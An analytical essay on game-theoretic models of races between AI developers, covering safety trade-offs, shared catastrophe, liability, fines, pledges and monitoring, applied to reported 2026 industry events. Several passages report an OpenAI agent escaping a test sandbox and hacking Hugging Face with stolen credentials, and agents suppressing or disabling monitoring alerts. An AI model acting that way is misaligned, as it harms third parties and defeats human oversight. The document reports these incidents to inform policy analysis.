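In an invented case, two teams have capabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The weaker team drops all its precautions and performs at 0.4. The stronger team can stay in front only if it cuts its safety level to 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. Against a rival with a capability of 0.1, it could keep a safety level of 0.4, and the chance would fall to 60 per cent. Competition for first place makes even the stronger team cut safety, and it cuts most when the race is close. As in the hidden-horizon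 game, the losers' lack of precautions does no harm.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that every developer ends up with a working product. Each chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past some unknown level they set off a catastrophe that kills everyone. The probability of catastrophe therefore depends only on the most reckless developer. A more careful developer can loosen its restrictions to the same level and improve its chance of winning without adding danger, so all developers end up equally reckless, at the level set by the one that values winning most.

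The next table uses the formula from Polborn's worked example to calculate the probability of catastrophe when developers value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe. In the less decisive contest, a developer twice as strong as a rival has 8 times the rival's odds of winning. Being only 7 per cent stronger has about the same effect in the more decisive contest.

| Developers | Less decisive contest | More decisive contest |
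|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

A single developer would take no risk. The race is most dangerous with two developers, and each additional competitor makes it safer. A small gain in strength is less likely to beat nine rivals than one, so loosening the restrictions brings a smaller benefit. But a developer destroyed in a catastrophe loses just as much however many rivals it has.

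However, the result applies only to the safest equilibrium. Complete recklessness by all developers is also an equilibrium, however many there are, because no developer can reduce the danger by being careful when the others are not.

A year later, Polborn co-authored *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which points the other way. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. The technology arrives sooner and, once it arrives, is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

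The two models address different questions about an extra competitor. In Polborn's earlier model, a newcomer takes no resources from anyone, and a cautious developer gives up only strength. In the later one, developers split a budget between safety and speed. An extra competitor shifts that split toward speed, plausibly because a firm in a crowded field is less likely to be the one whose technology matters, so it has less use for its own safety work.

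Polborn's result also holds only if the loss from a catastrophe is large compared with the prize. If a catastrophe destroyed little except the prize, the incentive to be reckless would grow in proportion to (N − 1)/N in his formula, which equals the threshold of 1 − 1/N in the hidden-horizon game with a large prize. In that game, a company that suffers a setback loses only its earnings from the race, and each company has less to lose when more of them share the prize.

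A greater loss wouldn't reverse the result there. Suppose a company lost 1,000 units on top of its earnings after a setback. Safe would become the best reply to Safe at a risk of 0.056 with two companies and 0.083 with five, so extra rivals would still make racing more tempting. A company half a step ahead of its rivals is certain to win however many there are, whereas in Polborn's contest a small advantage helps less when there are more rivals.

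Gan separates how hard each lab races from how much danger all the labs create together. If total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, labs race harder when there are more of them. Two labs put 11 per cent of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50 per cent, and four reach the maximum of 95 per cent. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 per cent. If each lab instead adds a fixed danger of its own, individual labs may slow down as others join, but total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because there are more sources of it.

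This second version seems more realistic for AI than one in which the most reckless developer alone sets the danger, since separate laboratories can make separate mistakes. Polborn's result is a good reason to doubt that each new competitor must make everyone else more reckless, but a weaker reason to expect less total danger.

### Racing toward a goal with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from reaching the goal when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value.

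An invented example shows how this can be rational. The first firm to finish gains 100 units if there is no catastrophe, but there is a 40 per cent chance of one, in which case every firm loses 200. For the winner, finishing is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so it would be better if nobody finished. But if a rival is going to finish anyway, a firm that stays out expects −80. If it joins with an even chance of winning, and its entry adds no danger, it expects −50. In the University of Chicago's news story about the paper, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda likewise explains that a firm suffers from the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

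This also helps explain why the head of a company might warn about AI while investing billions in it. A rule that applied to every company would spare this one a race it would rather not run. Bueno de Mesquita makes this argument about public calls for regulation, though a company could also support rules because they keep out new competitors.

More resources per firm always bring the technology sooner, but their effect on the probability of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because the firms spend some of them on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, instead of just restricting computing power.

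One firm may even be able to slow the race by itself. If it convinces its rivals that it will move carefully, they slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. But in Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each lab keeps whether or not it wins, where N is the number of labs. With two labs, any prize is large enough, but with three it must be more than 3 times that value, and with four more than 8 times. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. Even when they slow down, they do so less than a rule binding every lab would require.

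### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues' best-known result is that when the teams are hostile enough, the risk of disaster rises as they learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. In the invented case above, the stronger team kept its safety level at 0.1 because it knew its rival was close behind.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in their draft paper *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, trace this result to the assumption that the slightest advantage in performance decides the race. They model a race between two competitors in which luck also plays a part. Competitors who learn that they are close cut safety further, while those who learn that they are far apart compete less. If performance is decisive, the first effect is stronger and openness is dangerous. If luck plays a larger part, the second is usually stronger and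 openness makes the race safer.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause harm. Over the plausible range they consider, disaster becomes more likely as the loser's safety work matters more. Losers tend to be the weaker competitors, who cut more corners, and each side is tempted to rely on the other's precautions. If so, the hidden-horizon model leaves out a source of danger, because under its rules a losing company's Unsafe rounds harm nobody.

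Whether a closer race is more dangerous depends on how far behind the trailing state is and how hostile it is to the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can gamble on a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A trailing state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, doesn't gamble, and the danger rises if it catches up. But a hostile state that is only a little behind does gamble, and the danger falls if it draws level. The paper also finds that making a technology somewhat safer can increase the total risk, because states then use more powerful versions of it.

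A firm can know what a rival is doing now without knowing how capable that rival is. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any moment, and find that restraint is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden until release. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival notices. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high enough risk would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. When they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other gives up first.

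Players in the hidden-horizon game see their rival's progress after every round. Even this much openness doesn't protect them, because they can't undo a rival's lead once they have seen it. Openness supports restraint only if players can still do something about what they see.

Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every lab publishes its research findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each slows to the pace that is best for the labs as a group. In practice, labs would publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

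### Shared harm in the hidden-horizon game

Han and colleagues tested shared setbacks in the finish-line race by making a Safe company lose a fraction of its earnings when its Unsafe rival has a disaster. In a short race with a large prize, this changes almost nothing, because the Safe company has already lost the prize and has little left to lose. In a long race it leads to more Unsafe play, because caution brings less reward when a rival's disaster can wipe out the cautious company's earnings. The risk above which imitation favours Conditionally Safe companies rises from 0.25 to 0.33 if they lose half their earnings, and to 0.50 if they lose everything.

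Their variant leaves out any damage beyond the companies' earnings. To include it in the hidden-horizon game, suppose that a disaster destroys both companies' earnings and costs each of them a further L units. If both companies race, the danger could work in two ways. There could be a single danger of p, as in Polborn's model, or each company could add its own, so that both survive with probability (1 − p)². For companies that choose between Always Safe and Always Unsafe, the thresholds are:

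| Extra loss L | Safe is best reply to Safe above | Unsafe is best reply to Unsafe, single danger | Unsafe is best reply to Unsafe, separate dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | always | below 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.28 | always | below 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.056 | always | below 0.059 |

A larger loss L makes a company much less willing to start a race, but it gives a company more reason to leave one only if leaving reduces the danger. If the rival's racing already creates the whole danger, the company faces the same risk of losing L whether it races or stops, so the size of L doesn't affect its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about when to deploy advanced AI. The loss from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out, so its size doesn't deter anyone. If each company adds danger of its own, however, a company that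 stops removes its own part, so a larger L gives it more reason to stop.

It also assumes the rival will race whatever happens. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the firm in front, but that firm can pause and wants to when the risk is high. A firm can then stop and rely on its rival's wish to survive, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Deliberate trailing fares badly when harm is shared. The first row below recalls the payoffs against an Always Unsafe rival in the original game, and the others show what they become under shared harm, without any extra loss:

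| Who can cause a disaster at p = 0.9 | Trailing | Keeping pace |
|---|---|---|
| Winners, and it hits only them | 16.6 | 6.8 |
| Anyone, with a single danger set by the most reckless | 1.7 | 6.8 |
| Winners, each adding its own danger, and it hits everyone | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Every company, each adding its own danger, and it hits everyone | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Finishing second no longer protects a company in any of the cases where harm is shared, because the loser's earnings depend on the winner's luck. Trailing is still better than keeping pace in the third row, but only because that row assumes a company stops being dangerous once it falls behind. That assumption is hard to believe for two AI laboratories with similar systems. This weakens the prediction that companies settle into safe play when risk is high, since it relied on trailing to break up mutual racing.

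Shared harm does less to remove the temptation to overtake a Safe rival. If a disaster destroys only earnings, a company deciding whether to overtake its rival in the last round faces the same choice whether or not the rival also suffers. An extra loss can deter it, but at p = 0.9 this loss has to exceed about 400 units in a nine-round race and about 1,000 in a twenty-round race, where a single Unsafe round adds less risk. The loss would deter the company just as well if it fell on that company alone, since the company considers only its own share of the damage.

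When harm is shared, the overtaken company can threaten to retaliate by playing Unsafe, since its Unsafe rounds endanger both companies. At p = 0.9, switching to Unsafe in round five was worth 64.5 units when the rival could not retaliate. If the rival responds by playing Unsafe for the rest of the race, and each company adds its own danger, the switch is worth only about 48 units, less than the 59 from staying Safe. But by round ten, the leader's many Safe rounds have lowered its risk so much that switching is again the better choice, worth about 70 units compared with 64 for staying Safe. The threat delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, and a company that carried out the threat would also endanger itself.

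A commitment to caution also becomes more attractive. At p = 0.6, a company that commits to Always Safe leads its rival to play Unsafe once, take the lead and then play Safe. With private setbacks, the committed company expects only 8.6 units, compared with 27.2 from mutual racing. With a single shared danger and an extra loss of 100, it expects about 0 instead of −33. It still loses the prize, but its commitment leads the rival to avoid a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The commitment leaves the company better off once the extra loss is above about 37 units. This agrees with what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find, and it suggests that shared harm makes such a commitment worthwhile.

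These calculations leave out people outside the race. At p = 0.1, two Unsafe companies together earn 4.4 units more than two Safe ones, which made racing look harmless. But with a single 0.1 chance of disaster, a disaster that does outsiders more than 44 units of harm outweighs that gain on average. The companies would still race, because that harm doesn't appear in their payoffs.

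## Do AI companies play this game?

Results from the game apply to AI companies only if the companies face similar incentives. The argument needs five premises:

1. Safety work slows a company down.
2. A small lead at the end secures most of the value.
3. The cost of a failure falls on the company that caused it.
4. Companies can see what their rivals choose.
5. Nobody knows when the race will end.

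If all five premises hold, a company can gain by overtaking a careful rival at almost any level of risk, and the rival can do little about it. The second premise matters most, because sharing the prize removes most of the temptation to overtake.

### Safety work and speed

OpenAI and Anthropic both lost training time to caution in 2026. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported another pause in September. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security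 efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

But OpenAI lost those two weeks because carelessness had let its agents get loose, whereas an Unsafe company in the game never slows down. Some safety work may even make a company faster, by catching faults before they ruin a training run. One of OpenAI's new outside partners, Goodfire, will analyse models during training to help with debugging as well as safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

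A Safe company in the game needs 50 per cent more rounds than an Unsafe one to cover the same distance, while two weeks is only about 4 per cent of a year. But if the leader takes the whole prize, one Unsafe round would still turn a tie with a Safe rival into a win, even if the Unsafe speed were 1.04 instead of 1.5. So the first premise needs to be only slightly true, provided the second holds.

### What a lead is worth

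So far, a lead in AI has not secured most of the value. On 7 September 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first in the Artificial Analysis index, which ranks AI models. By 29 September, a newer Anthropic model led alone. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, about twice the figure that Sherwood News gave for 2025. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion by the end of July.

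A defender of the premise can answer that these revenues correspond to the round payoffs, which companies in the game also share until the end. The prize would come later, perhaps when AI systems can do most AI research and the first company to have them gains a permanent lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that being months behind could mean being "permanently left behind". Executives who believe this have a reason to race now, whether or not it is true.

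Present revenue can't settle that dispute, but the change of leader is relevant to another of the game's assumptions, that a company half a step behind an Always Unsafe rival can never catch up. This is why retaliation is so weak in the game. Real research depends partly on luck and new ideas, so a company that has fallen behind may recover, and the possibility that it will catch up makes it a much better deterrent.

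### Who pays for a failure

In the game, a setback comes only after a company has won or tied, and it harms only that company. But the July breach harmed another company first. It happened during testing, and OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's competitors also faced some of the consequences. *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary critical of the large AI companies, describes a federal investigation that covers Anthropic and others as well as OpenAI.

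The best evidence for the third premise is that OpenAI has suffered some of the consequences itself. It lost training time and now faces a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on 16 November. He alleges that the company put growth ahead of safety and that the breach was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

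Being sued is still much less severe than losing everything, and courts can make a company pay only if both the company and the courts survive the harm. The premise is therefore partly true for moderate failures but false for the catastrophes that worry people most. The models of shared harm showed that finishing second no longer protects a company in such catastrophes.

### What rivals can see

Participants in the experiment saw their rival's last choice and current progress after every round. AI companies can see each other's products, but much of their safety work happens in private.

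Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, partly because they feared leaks to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions and that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

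A player in the game can see its accumulated risk on a screen, but a company may not even know how much risk it is taking. According to the Associated Press, the California suit cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

The fourth premise thus holds much better for progress than for safety, which is a problem for Conditionally Safe (CS) play. A company that sees a rival release a powerful model early can't tell whether the rival cut corners on safety or had a better idea. If it responds to speed alone, it may start racing against a rival that was careful.

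### When the race ends

The fifth premise seems the most likely to hold. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and nobody can say when that would happen.

The model also assumes that after round five, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending each round, whatever the companies do, and that neither company knows more than the other about when it will end. If AI speeds up AI research, the chance of a decisive advance should rise as companies make progress. The company about to make that advance might also see it coming before its rivals do. A company that knows it is in the last round, while its rival does not, has a strong incentive to overtake.

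Companies also choose the dates of some events themselves, such as when they first sell shares to the public. Reuters notes that AI companies may soon do this at valuations of a trillion dollars or more. A temporary lead could be very valuable just before such a sale, so a race with a hidden end may contain several smaller races whose end dates the companies know.

### Restraint by one company and by several

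In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is conditional safety, but Anthropic's policy depends on where its rivals stand, while a CS company starts Safe and then responds to what its rival did. At most one company can have a significant lead over all the others, so if every company adopted such a policy, at most one would have to pause at any given time. Two companies that started level and followed the policy literally might never pause, whereas two CS companies would play Safe throughout.

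The policy protects a company from being careful alone, and a company with a lead can play Safe for a while without falling behind. Each Safe round against an Unsafe rival shrinks the lead by half a step, so a company two steps ahead would still be in front after three such rounds.

The pauses of August and September are better evidence of restraint, since OpenAI stopped work after its own incidents without waiting for a rival to stop. But they were limited and came under intense public scrutiny. They also don't show that either company was copying the other. Both may have reacted to the same news about what AI agents could do, just as two copies of Claude Opus 5 appeared to reciprocate because both had been given the same risk.

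The pledges on outside evaluators look more like reciprocity. In September, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators inside the company the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). But the two companies and Google had already been discussing a shared standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, and those talks may partly explain why OpenAI matched the pledge so quickly.

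Matching a promise is also easier than matching an action. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors receive some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including unreleased models and training data. But none can read the company's internal messages, according to a researcher quoted by Boise State Public Radio, and only two appear to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI says it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Mowshowitz considers the partners credible and the work valuable, but concludes that the access falls short of what Altman promised.

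### Prisoner's dilemma or Stag Hunt?

People who think an AI race is unavoidable often call it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side prefers to build no matter what the other does. The August 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that this preference depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad the players think it would be.

Its model has two sides that either build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or pause. Winning with an AI under control is worth W, and losing to a rival's controlled AI costs the same amount. With probability q, the winner loses control of its AI and both sides suffer a loss of D. If both pause, each gets zero. The payoffs to one side are:

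| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| Build | (1 − q)W − qD | −qD |

The entry for both building contains no W because each side is equally likely to win. Against a rival that builds, building is always better unless catastrophe is certain. Against a rival that pauses, building is worthwhile only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which means

q < W/(W + D).

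The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and a stag hunt above it. In a stag hunt, two sides that trust each other would both pause. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The essay notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

The hidden-horizon game also changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a Stag Hunt as the risk rises, if companies can choose only Always Safe or Always Unsafe. The label "prisoner's dilemma" therefore fits only some levels of risk.

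In the comments, one reader objects that winning might be at least as good as a catastrophe would be bad, which would put the threshold at 50 per cent or higher. An executive who hopes that superintelligence will save them from dying of old age might see it that way. The author answers that most government decision-makers don't take life extension into account, but concedes that heads of AI companies might.

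A Stag Hunt also requires trust. Let x be a side's estimate of the probability that its rival will pause. By the payoffs above, pausing is better when x is greater than (1 − q)W/(qD). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this gives:

| Probability of catastrophe q | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

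A side just above its threshold will build if it has even a small doubt. For both sides to hold back, each must also be above its own threshold. If one side thinks the danger is small, it will build regardless, and the other's best reply is to build too. According to the essay, verification is the hard part.

The strongest objection to the essay, however, is that companies have more than two options. Suppose q is 20 per cent and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. With W set to 1, a company that builds while its rival pauses can expect 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. But if it could win by skipping only a few precautions, at a risk of 2 per cent, it could expect 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.8. It would take that chance even if it fully trusted its rival. For the same reason, mutual Safe play breaks down in the hidden-horizon game once a company can play Unsafe in a few rounds.

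The essay's model seems right if superintelligence itself is dangerous, however carefully a company builds it. A treaty against building it could then be a Stag Hunt. The reply is more convincing for companies that are already building and must decide how much to test before the next release. Most of the choices described in this section are of that kind.

### How large a fine would have to be

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing transparency, commitment, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns in future versions of their experiment. So far, the arguments for each are based on calculation and simulation.

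Suppose two companies have played Safe for eight rounds, the ninth is the last, and the maximum risk p is 0.1. A company that stays Safe gets 8 + 1 + 50 = 59. If it alone plays Unsafe, it expects

(8 + 2.4 + 100) × (1 − 0.1/9) = 109.2.

A company that plays Unsafe in a round gains about 50 units, although the round itself yields only 1.4 more than a Safe one. A fine equal to what the company saved by cutting corners would therefore be about 36 times too low. If the rival also plays Unsafe in that round, the company expects 59.3 units from Unsafe and 8.6 from Safe, so the fine needed to deter it is almost the same.

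That assumes the regulator always finds out. Otherwise the fine has to rise in proportion:

| Chance of detection | Fine needed at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 25% | 201 |
| 10% | 502 |

A company that has earned 110.4 units can't pay 502 from those earnings. If the worst possible penalty is losing everything it earned in the race, the chance of detection must be at least 46 per cent.

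At this level of risk, the Unsafe round mostly moves the prize from one company to the other. Together the companies expect 117.8 units, compared with 118 if both stay Safe. Deterring Unsafe play makes sense mainly if a setback would also hurt people outside the race.

### Liability

The California suit seeks two kinds of payment that would have very different effects. One is a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). If each of the 80 alleged incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue in the tens of billions of dollars. A court might count many violations per incident, but the size of the penalty would still be unrelated to the prize for winning the race.

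The other is an order to give up any profits from the allegedly risky practices. The amount grows with the prize, so the order could deter a company where a fixed penalty can't. But it would be hard to prove which profits came from the risky practices, since careful work also contributes to what the same models earn.

Making companies pay for the harm they cause is a weaker deterrent when a single reckless decision rarely leads to disaster. In the nine-round example at p = 0.1, one Unsafe round adds only a 1.1 per cent chance of a setback. To outweigh a gain of 50 units, the company would have to expect a bill of about 4,500 units if the setback came. That is 45 times the prize and far more than the 400 or so needed at p = 0.9. A penalty for the conduct itself can apply before any disaster happens.

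Companies that lose the race would also face liability, whereas losers in the game do not suffer the setback. Holding losers liable is fairer to victims, but at p = 0.9 it would remove the reward for falling behind, and that reward can end mutual racing.

### Sharing the prize

In the same example, dividing the prize in proportion to progress reduces the fine needed for Unsafe play from 50 units to about 2. A regulator using both measures could therefore deter the last-minute dash with a fine that a company can afford.

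Under the proposed Windfall Clause, companies would agree in advance to share a large part of any enormous profit with society. This would make the winner's prize smaller without dividing it among the competitors. If the winner gave away 90 per cent, the fine needed would fall to about 6 units. However, Always Safe would still be the best reply to Always Safe only when the risk is above 0.56, because giving the money away also reduces what an Unsafe company stands to lose.

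### Monitoring

Monitoring alone would change little in the hidden-horizon game, since the players already see everything. It matters in the industry because violations must be detected before they can be penalized, and agreements depend on each side's confidence that the other is complying.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, states that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Under the letter's conditions, evaluators should keep editorial control and disclose what access they had. Companies should also bring in several organisations and let them report where they disagree.

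OpenAI's programme meets some of these conditions, since it involves four organisations and includes plans to publish results. But the first phase is small. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that covers the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

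Employees may also be afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, people are less likely to report a problem if they think they could lose their job for it.

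A rule against evaluators working at two labs at once would protect trade secrets, but it would also make it harder to compare companies by the same standard. A company needs that comparison to decide whether it can safely hold back.

### Sanctions and rewards between competitors

Competitors could also punish each other. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds a new strategy to the finish-line race. A company following it always plays Safe and slows down a rival that has just played Unsafe, perhaps by reporting misconduct or refusing to share knowledge. The punishment also slows the company that imposes it.

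If the punishment costs both companies the same speed, it still helps. With an Unsafe speed of 1.5, a race of 100 steps and a very large prize, imitation favours the punishing strategy over Always Unsafe above these risks:

| Speed lost by each company | Punishing strategy favoured above |
|---|---|
| 0 | p = 0.78 |
| 0.5 | p = 0.72 |
| 1 | p = 0.60 |
| 1.5 | p = 0.33 |

In the last row, the punishment removes the whole dilemma zone, though neither company can then finish the race. (The formula printed in the paper multiplies by the number of rounds where its own derivation divides. The table uses the derivation.)

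The finish-line race counts payoffs per round, so delaying an unsafe company makes its prize less valuable. The hidden-horizon game has no penalty for delay. If both companies slow down equally, the unsafe company stays ahead and takes the prize, so a sanction has to slow the unsafe company more than the company that imposes it.

Suppose the sanction reduces an Unsafe company's speed by 1 and a Safe company's by 0.3, the values the researchers use in later work. The speeds become 0.5 and 0.7. A company that has just gone half a step ahead then loses 0.2 of a step per round, and the punisher passes it in the third round. From round five on, the chance that the race ends before then is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. Counting the round payoffs and the setback, a permanent switch to Unsafe in round five stops being worthwhile once p is above about 0.18. In round twenty, after a long Safe record, the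 threshold is about 0.54. An efficient sanction thus restores much of the deterrence that ordinary retaliation lacks.

In the finish-line race, Han and colleagues find that such efficient sanctions also have a cost. When the risk is low and Unsafe play is better for both companies, they suppress it anyway. Rewards don't have this problem. A rewarding company always plays Safe and speeds up a Safe rival at some cost to its own speed. Imitation favours this strategy over Always Unsafe when

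p > 1 − (1 + gain to the rival − cost to the giver)/(3 × Unsafe speed).

If the giver gives up 1.5 in speed to add 3 to its rival's, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44. If the rival gains only as much as the giver loses, the threshold doesn't change. Rewarding companies mainly help Always Safe companies spread. They also remain rare themselves, because an Always Safe company accepts their help without giving any.

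Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows the risk, and that sanctions are stronger when the risk is clearly high. Rewards also require a government to spend money every time they work, while a fine that deters everyone never has to be collected. To match a fine of 50 units, the government would have to pay 50 to each of the two Safe companies, a total equal to the prize.

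### Binding pledges

A pledge can avoid punishing companies for taking sensible risks. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) let companies in the finish-line race agree beforehand to play Safe. The agreement holds only if both companies accept it. The other company or an outside institution can then sanction a company that accepts the agreement but plays Unsafe, and no other company faces a sanction.

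The most successful strategy depends on the risk. When the risk is low, most companies refuse the pledge and openly play Unsafe, which is better for both companies. At intermediate risk, most accept the pledge, play Safe and punish anyone who breaks it. When the risk is high, companies play Safe without needing a pledge. But if punishment is inefficient, some companies accept the pledge and then cheat.

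The totals for the hidden-horizon game show why this works. A company offers a pledge and races if its rival refuses. If the rival signs and keeps its word, each gets 59 units. If the rival refuses, both race and each gets 68(1 − p), as two Always Unsafe companies do. At p = 0.6 that is 27.2, so both should sign, and the company making the offer never risks being careful alone. At p = 0.1 it is 61.2, so neither signs. The pledge still needs a sanction of roughly 50 units to prevent a late dash.

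A voluntary pledge leaves out the interests of people who can't sign it. At p = 0.1, the companies would refuse the pledge even if a setback seriously harmed outsiders.

The agreements of 2026 are pledges with no sanction for breaking them. In September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. According to *Incumbent Advantage*, it has no enforcement mechanism, deadlines or penalties. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Such a body could still help by defining what counts as a breach, since nobody can enforce a promise as vague as "employee-like access".

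### Unequal networks of competitors

Cimpeanu and colleagues found less Unsafe play on networks in which a few companies have very many connections. They also made some companies play Safe permanently, starting with the best connected. When the race was short and the risk put it in the dilemma zone, converting this small minority led many others to play Safe too. The same intervention did little on a regular grid, where all companies have the same number of connections.

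Well-connected companies have this influence partly because they add up their earnings from many contests, which makes them look successful to others. When the researchers divided earnings by the number of competitors, most of the benefit disappeared. Companies can also become too cautious in a long race. Making the best-connected of a thousand companies permanently Safe was usually enough to make all of them Safe, even when taking risks would have been better for them.

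Regulators could concentrate on a few central companies in the wider industry, where many smaller firms compete with or imitate the largest. This approach looks less promising for the race among the leading labs, because they all compete directly with one another and none has the central position that gave these companies their influence.
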